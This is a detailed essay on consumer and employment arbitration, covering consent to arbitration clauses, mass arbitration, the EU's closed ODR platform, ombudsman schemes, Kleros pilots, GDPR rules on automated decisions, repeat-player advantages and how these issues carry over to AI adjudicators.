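Sommers's respondents knew little about their own contracts either. Of the 455 who said they had never agreed to arbitration, 451 had an account with a company that requires it. The survey updated a 2015 survey by the law professor Jeff Sovern and colleagues, who questioned 668 people and got similar results. American Banker's *Arbitration Clauses Trap Consumers with Fine Print* reports that at least 87 percent of the 303 people in the 2015 survey who denied ever agreeing to arbitrate had done so. Sovern also reported that none of the eight comprehension questions was answered correctly by most respondents.

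Some contracts let customers opt out of arbitration. Chase allows it by phone or in person within 60 days of opening the account, while the payment app Venmo requires a printed notice by post within 30 days. These deadlines will usually pass before anything goes wrong. Only 18 percent of Sommers's respondents knew that the contract they had just seen let them opt out, and three people recalled the 60-day limit. In an earlier study of credit cards by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, 27 percent of the arbitration agreements had an opt-out, but none of the cardholders surveyed had used one.

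### Why American courts enforce the clauses

Contract law generally binds customers who signed or clicked after a fair chance to read the terms, without requiring proof that they understood them. This rule is practical because companies could rely on almost none of their contracts if customers could escape any term they hadn't read.

In *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion*, customers charged about $30 in sales tax on phones advertised as free wanted to bring a class action. California's courts considered many class-action bans in consumer contracts unfair and refused to enforce them. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides this rule, because arbitration is "a matter of contract" and courts must enforce arbitration agreements on their terms. The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011).

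State courts can still strike down a clause for reasons that apply to any contract, such as extreme unfairness. But according to Sommers, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has held that a "meaningful" chance to opt out defeats one common argument for unfairness. Sommers's own results undercut that reasoning, because customers who don't know they can opt out can hardly make a meaningful choice about it.

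### How mass arbitration turned the clauses against companies

Few people will file an arbitration on their own over $30, so for years a ban on class actions ended most small claims. From about 2019, law firms began filing thousands of individual demands against a single company, whose contract usually required it to pay most of the fees. According to Mondaq's *Mass Arbitration*, 10,000 demands would cost more than $15 million under the American Arbitration Association's old fee schedule, or $1,500 per case in administrative fees alone.

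Lawyers for companies, writing in the National Law Review, object that these fees force companies to settle claims regardless of merit. The National Association of Consumer Advocates complains in *Forced Arbitration More Outrageous than Ever* (2025) that some companies refuse to pay fees they had agreed to, which stops the cases. Both complaints can be true, because a company that must spend $1,500 to contest a $30 claim has a reason to settle or stall whether or not the customer is right.

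The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* reports about 280,000 mass arbitration demands in 2024 and just under 105,000 in 2025, from roughly 90 group filings each year. Of the 6,360 consumer cases that had reached individual arbitration and closed in 2025, 72 percent settled and claimants withdrew 21 percent. Arbitrators decided fewer than 1 percent by award, compared with about 14 percent of ordinary consumer cases. An AI trained on awards would therefore learn almost nothing from these disputes.

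Companies responded by rewriting their terms. According to Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025), Samsung requires each customer to take part personally in a settlement conference before filing, and Snap moved to a provider under whose rules the parties split the fees or the loser pays them. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2022) notes that some prominent companies gave up arbitration agreements entirely. These companies had insisted on arbitration while it kept claims away, but preferred the courts once large numbers of customers began using arbitration.

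Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, moved their customers to a new arbitration provider, New Era, whose rules for mass claims the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce in October 2024. *Heckman v. Live Nation Entertainment*, in the Cardozo Journal of Conflict Resolution, recounts that the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. Ticketmaster then wrote new terms. According to TicketNews' *New Ticketmaster TCs Very Close to Line of Violating Arbitration Judgement* (2025), they treat 75 or more similar demands as a mass arbitration and cap the customers' combined share of the fees at $2,500.

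A company could write an AI adjudicator into its standard terms in the same way. Cheap decisions would also remove the pressure that fees create. If an AI-assisted case cost the company $100, 10,000 demands would cost it $1 million instead of $15 million, and it could afford to fight them all. More customers would get a decision on their claim, which would help those with strong cases. But customers would lose their main bargaining tool and would depend heavily on the AI being fair.

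### Choosing once the dispute exists

According to Liu, a buyer and seller on Taobao who couldn't settle a dispute could choose to have either an employee or a jury decide it. A party unhappy with the jury's decision could ask Taobao's staff to re-examine the case. By then both sides knew what the dispute was about and had seen most of the evidence, so they knew much more than a bank customer does when opening an account.

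A choice made at this stage is better informed, but it can also be tactical. Sellers won only about 38 percent of the jury cases that Kwan and colleagues studied. If buyers alone could pick the forum, those who knew this figure had a reason to pick the jury, and sellers had consented only by opening a shop on Taobao.

Requiring both parties to agree solves that problem but lets either party block the process by refusing. The AI Arbitrator has this requirement, and it had produced no award by March 2026. A contractor who owes $40,000 may be in no hurry to get a decision, and loses little by refusing. The European Union applied the same requirement on a much larger scale, with worse results.

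### The EU platform that traders ignored

The EU opened its Online Dispute Resolution platform to the public in February 2016. A consumer with a complaint about an online purchase filled in a form, and the platform sent the trader a request to use an approved dispute body. If the trader didn't agree within 30 days, the platform closed the case.

Most traders never answered the complaints consumers made through the European ODR platform. The European Commission's *Functioning of the European ODR Platform* (2021) covers 17,461 complaints from 2020. The platform closed 89 percent of them automatically, traders refused 6 percent, consumers withdrew 4 percent and 1 percent reached a dispute body. In a later impact assessment, the Commission counted 177,127 complaints from 2016 to 2022, of which 3,608 (2 percent) went to a dispute body and 1,490 (0.8 percent) ended with an outcome.

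The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which abolished the platform, justifies this by stating that no more than 200 cases a year went to a dispute body. The Commission's figures give an average of about 515 referrals and 213 outcomes a year, so the lawmakers seem to have confused referrals with outcomes. Correcting the mistake wouldn't have saved the platform, because technical maintenance cost more than half a million euros a year, which in 2022 came to over 4,600 euros for each of the 107 outcomes.

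A trader's silence did not always mean a decision to refuse. The platform needed a working email address for the trader. Checks in 2018 found that fewer than 30 percent of traders displayed both the address and the link to the platform, as the law required. Some traders warned customers that they wouldn't answer complaints sent through the platform. Even traders legally required to use a dispute body could ignore the request without penalty. Publicity campaigns and better design made no lasting difference.

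In the Commission's exit survey, 20 percent of consumers who responded said their dispute had been resolved, mostly because the trader contacted them directly. Many traders were apparently willing to pay a refund but not to let a third party decide whether they owed one.

The EU's online dispute resolution platform stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed on 20 July. The European Commission had proposed the closure in 2023 alongside a revision of the EU's directive on alternative dispute resolution, according to the University of London's *The End and Next Generation of EU Single Entry ODR Platform* (2025).

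American customers are bound to arbitrate if they do nothing, whereas European traders didn't have to take part unless they agreed to. The great majority in both systems did nothing, so a high rate of agreement to an AI adjudicator would be little evidence of consent unless we also knew what happened to people who didn't respond.

### Decisions that bind only the company

Ombudsman schemes avoid the deadlock by setting different consent rules for the two sides. At Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, a final decision binds the firm if the consumer accepts it, and a consumer who rejects it can still go to court. Each EU country decides whether traders must take part in dispute resolution and whether the outcome binds them, according to a Commission report published by EU Monitor.

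Argentina has a voluntary version, the *Defensor del Cliente*, or customer ombudsman. The government created it in 2018, and the Subsecretaría de Defensa del Consumidor y Lealtad Comercial revised it in August 2025 through *Disposición 893/2025* (2025), often called Resolution 893/2025. A company that joins nominates one ombudsman or a pool from which odd-numbered panels can be drawn by lot. Nominees must be individual people, and a national consumer office must approve them. If the parties don't settle, the ombudsman issues an opinion, which binds the company once the consumer accepts it. A consumer who rejects it can still use every other route, including court.

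Suppose a customer claims 100 dollars and the ombudsman awards 60. The customer can take the 60 or sue for the full sum, but the company can't reject the award. This is a bad deal for the company in any single case, but over thousands of cases the company may save money by avoiding court costs if enough customers accept the ombudsman's opinion.

This arrangement suits an AI adjudicator fairly well, because the consumer reads the decision before it becomes final. If the AI overlooks a receipt, the consumer can point to it and reject the decision. The protection is weaker for someone who can't tell that 60 dollars is too little, and the company has no such protection. An institution should also be careful about training a model on consumers' responses. Only consumers can reject a decision, so a model trained to avoid rejections would learn to favour them.

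### Kleros's pilots in Argentina and a case in Mexico

Kleros has been trying to move from blockchain disputes into ordinary consumer complaints. In its annual update, Kleros reports three Argentine projects up to the end of 2025:

| Partner | Cases | What is known about legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon, a cryptocurrency exchange | Nearly 120 | Use is optional; no official status reported |
| A court in Lavalle, Mendoza province | 3 | Kleros calls it a "jury opinion" layer |
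| Consumer Protection Office of the city of Junín | Nearly 15 | Described as alternative dispute resolution |

Lemon has more than 2.5 million users, and CriptoTendencias' *Lemon descentraliza la justicia en materia de consumo* describes the Kleros procedure as entirely optional. On its page for businesses, Kleros advertises 90 percent "user retention" at Lemon but doesn't explain how the figure was measured. Like eBay's spending ratio, retention doesn't show whether the decisions were right.

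The Mendoza pilot has stronger official backing. Judge María Fernanda Díaz directs it at a local court that handles minor cases, under an agreement with the province's Supreme Court (Poder Judicial de Mendoza, *Convenio Marco SCJM Cooperative Kleros*, 2024). Díaz first tried the system on simulated disputes, according to CriptoTendencias' *Kleros una herramienta digital para juicios por jurados*. The phrase "jury opinion" suggests that the jurors advise and the judge decides, but three real cases are too few to show how much the advice influences the decision.

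Kleros goes too far when it claims that Resolution 893/2025 gives it "legal force comparable to that of traditional court decisions". The resolution doesn't mention Kleros, and it gives force to opinions from people whom the government has approved by name, so anonymous jurors don't qualify. On its business page, Kleros says more modestly that its use as an ombudsman is "being explored". Kleros (2026) reports in a February development update that its software for Argentine consumer disputes was still in testing and "gated", which probably means that only jurors with a particular credential can serve. A gated pool of approved people could fit the resolution, but Kleros would lose some of the openness it was built for.

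Two people in Mexico found another way to give a Kleros decision legal force. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration Tech Toolbox*, their lease required a human arbitrator to put any dispute to Kleros. The arbitrator included the jurors' decision in an ordinary award, which a Mexican court enforced in May 2021. *Decentralised Justice and the New York Convention*, on the same blog, points out that the court enforced only the human's award, and that the arbitrator had adopted the jurors' decision without meaningful scrutiny. Without such an award, a Kleros decision may be unenforceable abroad because it has no seat, the place whose law governs an arbitration.

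The arbitrator in the Quebec case also signed a decision that came from elsewhere, and the court annulled the award. One important difference is that the landlord and tenant in Mexico had agreed to the delegation in their contract. Their consent wouldn't excuse a bad decision, but neither could complain that the process surprised them.

### What a learning adjudicator has to ask

A general agreement to "use AI" is not enough when the AI adjudicator learns from its cases. The parties may accept AI in principle but object to a particular version of the model, or accept the decision but not want their files used to train later versions. They also need to know whether they can withdraw.

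The American Arbitration Association asks both parties whether they accept AI, but its published answers to parties' questions don't cover which version of the model is used, whether their case may be used for training, or whether they can withdraw after opting in. The systems with human jurors had less need to ask about AI, but Kleros has since run language models on past and current cases to compare them with its jurors. In its update on the experiments, Kleros doesn't mention asking the parties for consent.

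A new version of the model may decide the same case differently, so changing versions mid-case is a little like replacing the arbitrator. The risk is small when parties opt in and get an award about nine weeks later. It is much larger with a clause in standard terms, where a customer may agree in 2026 to an adjudicator that won't exist until 2029. An institution could identify the version when the case begins and keep it fixed until the award.

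Training an AI on the parties' file mainly benefits the institution and later parties, whereas a decision on their case helps to settle their own dispute. The AI Arbitrator was trained on construction awards from disputes filed before it existed, so the parties can't have considered this use when they filed.

A dispute file also belongs to two sides, and both would need to agree to its use in training. If 60 percent of parties agreed, and their choices were independent, both sides would agree in only 36 percent of cases. These might be unusually friendly disputes, or ones without trade secrets, which would make the training sample unrepresentative. An institution could get many more files by including everyone who doesn't opt out, but Sommers's results suggest that most parties wouldn't notice. A better compromise would be to ask for consent separately, before the result is known, and charge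 the same fee whatever the answer. If the institution waited until after the award, losers would probably refuse more often.

Parties can't have an unlimited right to withdraw, because whoever expected to lose would use it. The last chance to withdraw from an AI-led process should come before either side learns anything about the draft decision. Withdrawing a case file from AI training is harder. The EU's online dispute resolution platform had to delete personal data within six months of a case's end, and the regulation that closed the platform required the deletion of all remaining case information by 20 July 2025. But an institution could delete its files and still be running a model trained on them. It could at least promise to leave a withdrawn file out of the next training run and to retire the older model by a stated date.

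### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly serious way. A binding award would normally have such an effect. The right protects individuals, so a consumer could invoke it but a company couldn't.

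The restriction on automated decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would make automated decisions easier to justify on the basis of a contract.

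European regulators say that human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and does more than a token check. An arbitrator's signature alone may therefore not exempt an award. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, an AI's draft award might count as the decision if arbitrators nearly always adopt it. No court has yet settled that point for arbitration, but an institution could better defend itself if it kept records of how often and how heavily its arbitrators revised the drafts.

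Article 22 doesn't give parties a say over model versions. Training on their personal data falls under the rest of the GDPR, where consent is only one of several legal grounds. But an institution that relies on consent must ask for it specifically, explain what it covers, keep the request distinct from its other terms, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. A clause deep in a 28-page account agreement, with an opt-out by post, would not meet these requirements.

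## Do companies that appear often win more often?

A bank customer will probably use the arbitration clause in an account agreement once, if ever, while the bank may use it hundreds of times a year. Lawyers call the bank a repeat player and the customer a one-shotter. Galanter made the distinction famous in his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which argued that repeat players have the advantage even when judges apply the rules impartially.

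Galanter defines a repeat player as a party that has been in court before, expects to return, has little at stake in any one case and has the resources to plan for the long run. An insurance company is a typical example. The definition excludes the victim of a car accident, as well as someone repeatedly arrested for drunkenness, who is often in court but too poor to benefit from the experience.

The insurer writes the contract and keeps its records with disputes in mind. It employs specialists and spreads their cost over many cases, and its staff get to know the people who run the court. Galanter quotes an observer of small-claims courts who noticed that a clerk believed creditors more readily than debtors because the clerk knew the creditors. The insurer can also risk losing one case to get better results on average, whereas an accident victim may have to accept a low offer because losing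 would be ruinous.

Repeat players can also "play for rules". They settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one, so published decisions gradually come to favour them. This matters less in arbitration, where awards are mostly private and don't bind later arbitrators. But Galanter points out that playing for rules can work without formal precedent, as long as the outcome of one case influences the next in a way the repeat player can predict. An AI trained on past awards would meet that condition.

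Galanter called these ideas speculative. A later commentary, *A Classic at 25*, objected that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation. Researchers have since learned more about arbitration, where the parties usually have some say in who decides the case.

### Why one company might win more than another

Suppose a phone company wins 85 percent of its arbitrations and a local gym wins 60 percent. The phone company may have settled the claims it expected to lose, or its complaints department may resolve most strong claims before they reach arbitration. It may also have better lawyers, who would help it in any court.

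Arbitration offers other ways to gain an advantage. The phone company may keep notes on how arbitrators decide and reject the generous ones, while the customer sees a list of unfamiliar names. Arbitrators usually earn nothing unless someone picks them, so they may lean towards the party that will be choosing again. The organization that runs the arbitration, known as the provider, may want to keep a client that brings it thousands of cases. It could please that client by assigning the cases to arbitrators who already tend to agree with the client, without corrupting any of them.

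These explanations call for different remedies. Paying arbitrators a salary would remove their financial interest in being hired for the next case, but it wouldn't change which claims the company settles. Publishing arbitrators' records would help customers only where they have a say in who hears their case.

### How a fair arbitrator can produce a 94 percent win rate

Suppose customers bring 1,000 claims against a company, 400 strong and 600 weak, and a perfectly fair arbitrator upholds every strong claim and rejects every weak one. If the company settles nothing, it wins 60 percent of the cases. If it settles 360 of the strong claims, 40 strong and 600 weak ones remain, and it wins 600 of 640, or 94 percent. A company that faces the same claims but settles only 100 strong ones wins 600 of 900, or 67 percent.

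The company with the 94 percent win rate paid 360 customers without contesting their claims, while the other made 300 customers with good claims go all the way to an award. Anyone who saw only the awards would wrongly suspect the first company instead of the second.

Settlement can also hide bias. If customers know that arbitrators favour a company, they may drop doubtful claims, accept low offers and pursue only their strongest cases. The company's win rate could then look ordinary. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued more generally in 1984 that parties settle the cases whose results they can predict, so the remaining cases tend to be close ones, whatever the legal standard.

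### What researchers found in the awards

*Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997, published under the name Lisa Bingham) is the earliest of the main studies. It covered 270 awards from 1993 and 1994 and found a very large gap in outcomes between employers that appeared once and those that appeared more often. Part of the gap may have come from the kind of employee involved. Early samples often included senior executives with individually negotiated contracts, who tend to win more than employees bound by a standard company policy.

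A California law passed in 2003 gave researchers much better data. It requires arbitration providers to publish the outcome of each consumer case and the names of the company and the arbitrator. It also covers employment cases in which the employer wrote the arbitration agreement. The American Arbitration Association publishes these details for cases across the country. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) used them to examine every award the association reported under employer-written agreements from 2003 to 2007. Employees won 21.4 percent of these cases. The average award, counting losses as zero, was $40,546 against employers that appeared once and $16,134 against those that appeared more than once.

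Results from consumer cases were less consistent. *Statement of Christopher R. Drahozal* (2009), testimony to Congress about a study by the Searle Civil Justice Institute, reported no significant difference under the usual definition of a repeat player. In 2015, David Horton and Andrea Cann Chandrasekher found a significant difference in a sample nearly six times as large.

| Study | Awards | Claimants' win rate against one-time companies | Claimants' win rate against repeat companies |
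|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler | 270, mostly employment, 1993–94 | 71% | 16% |
| Colvin | 1,213 employment, 2003–07 | 31.6% | 16.9% |
| Drahozal | 240 consumer, 2007 | 55.3% | 51.8% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher | 1,407 consumer, 2009–13 | 42% | 31% |

Consumer Finance Monitor's *New Empirical Study of AAA Arbitrations Is a Study in Contradictions* (2015) objected that earlier researchers, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had not found this effect. The objection is fair for the Searle study. But the Bureau counted how often repeat players appeared and did not compare their win rates, so its report doesn't contradict the finding.

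The usual definition of a repeat player is also crude, since it puts a company with two cases in five years in the same group as one with two hundred. Chandrasekher and Horton (2019), in *Arbitration Nation*, sorted companies by how often they appeared in 40,680 cases from four providers. In several types of dispute, claimants did worse against the most frequent companies than against companies that appeared once, but they did no worse against occasional repeat players.

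In the 2015 sample, consumers whose lawyers often appeared in arbitration won less often than consumers with no lawyer, at 32 percent of cases compared with 37 percent. Some of these lawyers filed dozens of nearly identical claims against the same company, so they may have brought weaker cases than people who took the trouble to represent themselves.

### Bias or better settlements?

The Searle study gives the best-known evidence that settlement explains the difference. When it used a different definition of a repeat player, based on the association's own records of companies, consumers won 43.4 percent of cases against repeat companies and 56.1 percent against others. But the parties resolved 71.1 percent of claims against repeat companies before any award, compared with 54.6 percent against others. Drahozal concluded that repeat companies were probably settling the stronger claims.

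Of every 100 claims against repeat companies, 28.9 reached an award and consumers won 12.5. Of every 100 against other companies, 45.4 reached an award and consumers won 25.5. The repeat companies had therefore disposed of 16.5 more claims early. If both groups faced the same mix of claims, this explanation accounts for the whole gap only if consumers would otherwise have won about 13 of those 16.5, by a rough calculation. A company with good lawyers might dispose of that many strong claims early. But the testimony doesn't show how strong the settled claims were or what the customers received for them, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

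Colvin checked whether employers did better when they met the same arbitrator more than once, because settlement would explain such an effect less easily. Among repeat employers, employees won 18.6 percent of cases where the employer and arbitrator met only once and 12.0 percent where they met more than once. A company that settles strong claims presumably does so whoever the arbitrator is, so the difference suggests that employers had learned which arbitrators to choose, or that some arbitrators favoured regular customers.

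Even this test has a weakness, because an employer with 50 cases is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than an employer with two, and it may also be better at settling. A repeat pairing may therefore only show that the employer appears often. Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* reports a later study by Horton and Chandrasekher that separated employers by how often they appeared. The most frequent employers won more, but pairings made no difference. Colvin and a colleague, however, found a pairing effect again in 2,802 awards, using a model that also included each employer's number of appearances. The two teams still disagree about whether pairings matter.

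Companies that appear often might win more often for reasons that have little to do with arbitration. In an early draft whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Chanrasekhar & Horton paper examines the source of the repeat player effect*, Chandrasekher and Horton used 4,570 consumer awards to compare two explanations, that companies improve with each arbitration or that certain companies win because they are, for example, large and well advised. The results fitted the second explanation better. If that holds up, the same companies would probably also do well in court, and sending their customers there would not remove the advantage.

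### Choosing the arbitrator from a random list

Disputes between investors and stockbrokers offer stronger evidence about the choice of arbitrator. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 such cases from 1998 to 2019. The industry's regulator, FINRA, handles all of them, so neither side can choose another provider. FINRA's software randomly draws a list of potential arbitrators, traditionally ten, for each seat on the panel. Under the rules in force from 2007, each side could strike four names and had to rank the rest. The arbitrator with the best combined ranking got the job.

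The ten arbitrators can be numbered from 1, the friendliest to customers, to 10, the friendliest to the industry. If both sides know the arbitrators well, the brokerage strikes 1 to 4, the customer strikes 7 to 10, and either 5 or 6 hears the case. If the customer strikes names blindly, the brokerage still strikes 1 to 4, and the arbitrator will be between 5 and 10. Picking one of those six at random would give an average of 7.5, and the brokerage's rankings push it higher.

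Egan and colleagues estimated how friendly each arbitrator was to the industry by comparing awards in similar cases. In a typical case, where the customer asked for $240,000, an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry than average made a $33,600 difference. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 percent more likely to be chosen than customer-friendly ones. For 536 cases, the researchers could also compare the chosen arbitrators with the others on the same list, and settlement can't easily explain a preference between them. The brokerages' advantage grew with their experience and shrank when customers hired a lawyer who specialised in arbitration.

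Arbitrators' own incentives can also favor the industry, though less visibly. They earn fees only for the cases they hear, so an arbitrator who expects brokerages to strike colleagues who are generous to customers has a reason to be slightly less generous than the others. If they all think this way, the whole list becomes more favorable to the industry. A well-informed customer can still avoid the worst arbitrators, but can't choose a generous one if none are left.

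To estimate the size of this shift, Egan and colleagues fitted a model of the arbitrators' choices to the data. They calculate that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60 percent of that difference comes from the brokerages' better use of strikes and 40 percent from competition among arbitrators. In the model, doubling arbitrators' pay would cut awards by $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to lose by not being picked. These dollar figures depend on the model's assumptions, whereas the 50 percent difference in selection comes directly from the records.

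The finding that experience helps brokerages seems to conflict with the draft by Chandrasekher and Horton. This may be because the American Arbitration Association normally appointed the arbitrator itself in the consumer cases they studied earlier, so a company's notes on arbitrators would have been less useful. However, Egan and colleagues describe the large providers' selection systems as broadly similar.

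### The National Arbitration Forum

A provider can favour repeat players even if its arbitrators don't. The National Arbitration Forum specialised in claims by credit card companies and debt collectors against people who hadn't paid. Drahozal lists studies that put the companies' win rate there between 67.9 percent and more than 99 percent. The estimates vary largely because researchers disagreed about how to count dismissed cases. In court papers, First USA Bank reported winning 19,618 cases and losing 87.

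Creditors also win nearly all the time in court. In a study of New York City's civil court, 82 percent of consumer credit lawsuits ended in a judgment for the creditor because the customer never responded. We can therefore learn little about the arbitrators from a debt collector's 95 percent win rate.

In July 2009 Minnesota's attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the forum, alleging that it presented itself as neutral while hiding its ties to the debt collection industry. According to the complaint, an investment group had put money into both the forum and a major debt collection business. Within days the forum agreed to stop taking consumer cases, so no court tested the allegations.

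Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who had arbitrated for the forum, described how a provider could influence results without telling arbitrators how to decide. After she ruled against a credit card company in one case, the forum stopped giving her that company's other cases. If a provider replaces arbitrators this way, the company will win more often than it should even if every remaining arbitrator is sincere.

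### Complainants who choose the provider

The forum continued to handle disputes over internet domain names, in which a trademark owner claims that someone else has registered its name in bad faith and asks for the domain. ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names, introduced the procedure in 1999. The trademark owner pays the fee and chooses a provider from an approved list, and the person who registered the name has no say in that choice.

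In his 2001 study *Fair.com?*, Michael Geist of the University of Ottawa examined about 3,000 of these decisions. Complainants won about 82 percent of cases at the World Intellectual Property Organization and 83 percent at the National Arbitration Forum, but only 63 percent at eResolution, a smaller rival. The two providers where complainants won more often received more than 90 percent of the cases, and eResolution closed later in 2001.

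Geist also found that complainants won 83 percent of cases when the provider chose a single panelist, and 60 percent when the parties helped choose a panel of three. At the National Arbitration Forum, six people decided more than half of the single-panelist cases, and complainants won about 94 percent of the cases those six decided.

The International Trademark Association, which represents trademark owners, replied that many people who register a disputed name never answer the complaint. These cases mostly go to a single panelist, and complainants win them more often than contested ones. This is a good answer to the comparison of panels, but it explains the gap between providers only if eResolution received fewer uncontested cases. Jay Kesan and Andres Gallo later argued that complainants also cared about how quickly and efficiently a provider worked. But whatever the panelists' motives,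 a provider that depends on complainants for its income risks losing business if it often rejects their complaints.

### How the advantage could move to AI

A company's notes on thousands of arbitrators would lose most of their value if a single AI decided every case. But a company that writes the contract might be able to choose the AI. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written entirely by people from Kleros, warns that a company would have a strong incentive to name a model that tends to rule for it. In the paper's test, two models decided the same 99 customer disputes. One ruled for the customer in 3 of them and the other in 14.

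They recommend lists of approved models, disclosure of the version used, a right to challenge it and panels of several models. A list wouldn't be enough if the company could pick its own model from it, so the provider would have to draw one at random for each case. A panel would cancel out the quirks of individual models, but as with Taobao's juries, adding members would strengthen any leaning they all shared. The domain-name cases suggest that even if each provider used only one model, companies could still choose the provider whose model suited them.

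Companies can also learn what succeeds with an AI, and the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator could help them. According to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association designed the simulator for construction disputes but also plans to extend the AI Arbitrator to disputes between insurers and healthcare providers, where some parties have thousands of similar cases.

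Suppose each simulation costs $100 and an insurer with 500 cases a year tests 20 ways of presenting a standard defence. If the best version wins 4 more cases in every 100, the insurer wins 20 more cases that year for $2,000, which is $4 for each of its 500 cases. A small clinic with a single $5,000 claim would have to spend the same $2,000 to raise its chance of winning by 4 percentage points, which is worth only $200, so it would be sensible not to run the tests.

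Notes on a human arbitrator are useful only when that arbitrator is proposed for a case, and brokerages must base them on a few awards per person. What an insurer learns about a model applies to every case the model decides, at least until the provider updates it. But a cheap simulator could help one-time parties more than anything they have now, because most of them don't know what their claim is worth. An institution could keep that benefit and limit the insurer's advantage by giving both sides in each dispute the same number of free simulator runs and banning tests outside a real case.

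Awards involving repeat players would also make up most of the training data. In the 2015 consumer study, 71 percent of the awards involved a company that appeared more than once. A model trained on such awards would learn those companies' contracts, forms and usual defences. Its training data would also leave out the claims they chose to settle.

In the example of 1,000 claims, suppose 80 percent of customers with strong claims have an email proving that they complained promptly, and so do 20 percent of customers with weak claims. Then 320 strong claims and 120 weak ones include the email, so 73 percent of customers who have it deserve to win. After the company settles 360 typical strong claims, only 32 strong ones with the email remain, alongside the same 120 weak ones. A model trained on the awards would estimate that a customer with the email has a 21 percent chance of winning, even though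 the decisions were all fair.

While the company keeps settling, this estimate will be about right for the cases the model decides. But once the company knows that the model gives such customers a 21 percent chance of winning, it has much less reason to settle with them. If it stops, hundreds of strong claims will go to a model trained on almost none. The company could deliberately produce the same effect by settling every dispute over a doubtful contract term, so that the training data includes no customer wins on that point. Galanter described repeat players settling cases in the same way to avoid unfavorable precedents.

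To find out which claims settlements remove from the record of decided cases, a developer could ask both sides for permission to use a random sample of settled files and have people decide them as if they had gone to arbitration. Those decisions wouldn't bind anyone. Adding settled files to the training data and counting each one as a win for the customer wouldn't correct the record, because companies also pay small sums to get rid of weak claims. Without the sample decisions, a developer should at least treat a company's win rate as covering only the claims it fought.

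### An adjudicator with no fees to protect

Supporters of AI adjudication can point out that a model, unlike an arbitrator, has no personal interest in future fees and no social ties to the company's lawyers. Using a model would also make strike lists useless if the parties had no choice of model.

In a hybrid system, though, a human arbitrator still signs the award and earns a fee for each case. The American Arbitration Association assigns the arbitrator, and although the parties can object, the association still controls the selection. It also has its own fees to protect, and it decides which model to use, when to update it and whether to keep an update that upsets large clients. Companies would still settle strong claims early and employ better lawyers.

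A model can also learn a bias that incentives created in past human decisions. If competition made securities arbitrators less generous to customers, as Egan and colleagues estimate, a model trained on their awards would also give customers less. Replacing the arbitrators with that model would therefore keep awards lower, even though the model doesn't face the same competition.

### Swapping the names

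One clear advantage of AI over human arbitrators is that researchers can give it the same case twice. An arbitrator will remember a dispute they have decided, but a model can decide one version of a file and then start afresh on another that differs only in the company's name.

In an identity-swap test, researchers take real files and replace a frequent company's name with that of an invented firm. They must also change logos, addresses, email domains and distinctive contract wording, since a model could recognise the company from those. Suppose the swap changes the result in 40 of 1,000 files, and in 30 of those the company wins only under its real name. If the name made no difference, the changes would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in 400 tests. The researchers should also run unchanged files several times, because some models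 give different results for the same file.

A model can pass this test and still favour repeat players. It might give more weight to a neat chronology with numbered exhibits than to a customer's angry email, and large companies are better at producing the chronology. To detect this, researchers would have to keep the facts and names the same and swap the two sides' styles of presentation. They could also add strong claims of the kind that companies usually settle, with the correct result agreed in advance, to see whether training had biased the model towards ruling against customers.

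The human reviewers need a similar test, because an arbitrator who recognises an important client may edit the same draft differently. Researchers could give arbitrators the same file and draft, randomly assigning some to see the real company name and others an invented one, and compare the final awards. Providers could run both tests before each new version goes into use and publish the results, so that customers don't have to trust that the company that wrote the contract chose a fair adjudicator.

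## Do appeals catch wrong decisions?

A consumer who loses because a juror or a model misread the file may be able to appeal, and a successful appeal corrects the decision. Appeals can also make decision-makers more careful, because they know someone may check their work, and can help whoever runs the system see where it goes wrong. A system can achieve one of these without the others. For example, eBay automatically granted every first appeal from bidders accused of not paying, which protected innocent bidders but gave eBay no way to learn how many accusations were false.

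### Few losers appeal

eBay India's Community Court allowed no further appeal, so its mistakes stood. Taobao let parties take a jury's decision to its staff, but hardly anyone did. Kwan and colleagues found fewer than 100 of their 618,329 cases marked as appealed, which is less than one in 6,000. They estimate that bias among jurors changed the result in at most about 2 percent of cases. At that upper limit, even if every appeal came from someone who lost for that reason, more than 99 percent of those people didn't appeal. The data may have missed some appeals, but Taobao's managers also thought they were rare.

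People appeal much more often in court, where the sums are usually larger and most parties have lawyers. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that litigants appealed 15 percent of the state civil trials that ended in 2005, including 20 percent of contract trials and 11 percent of injury and other tort trials. Losers in arbitration have much less recourse, because American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds.

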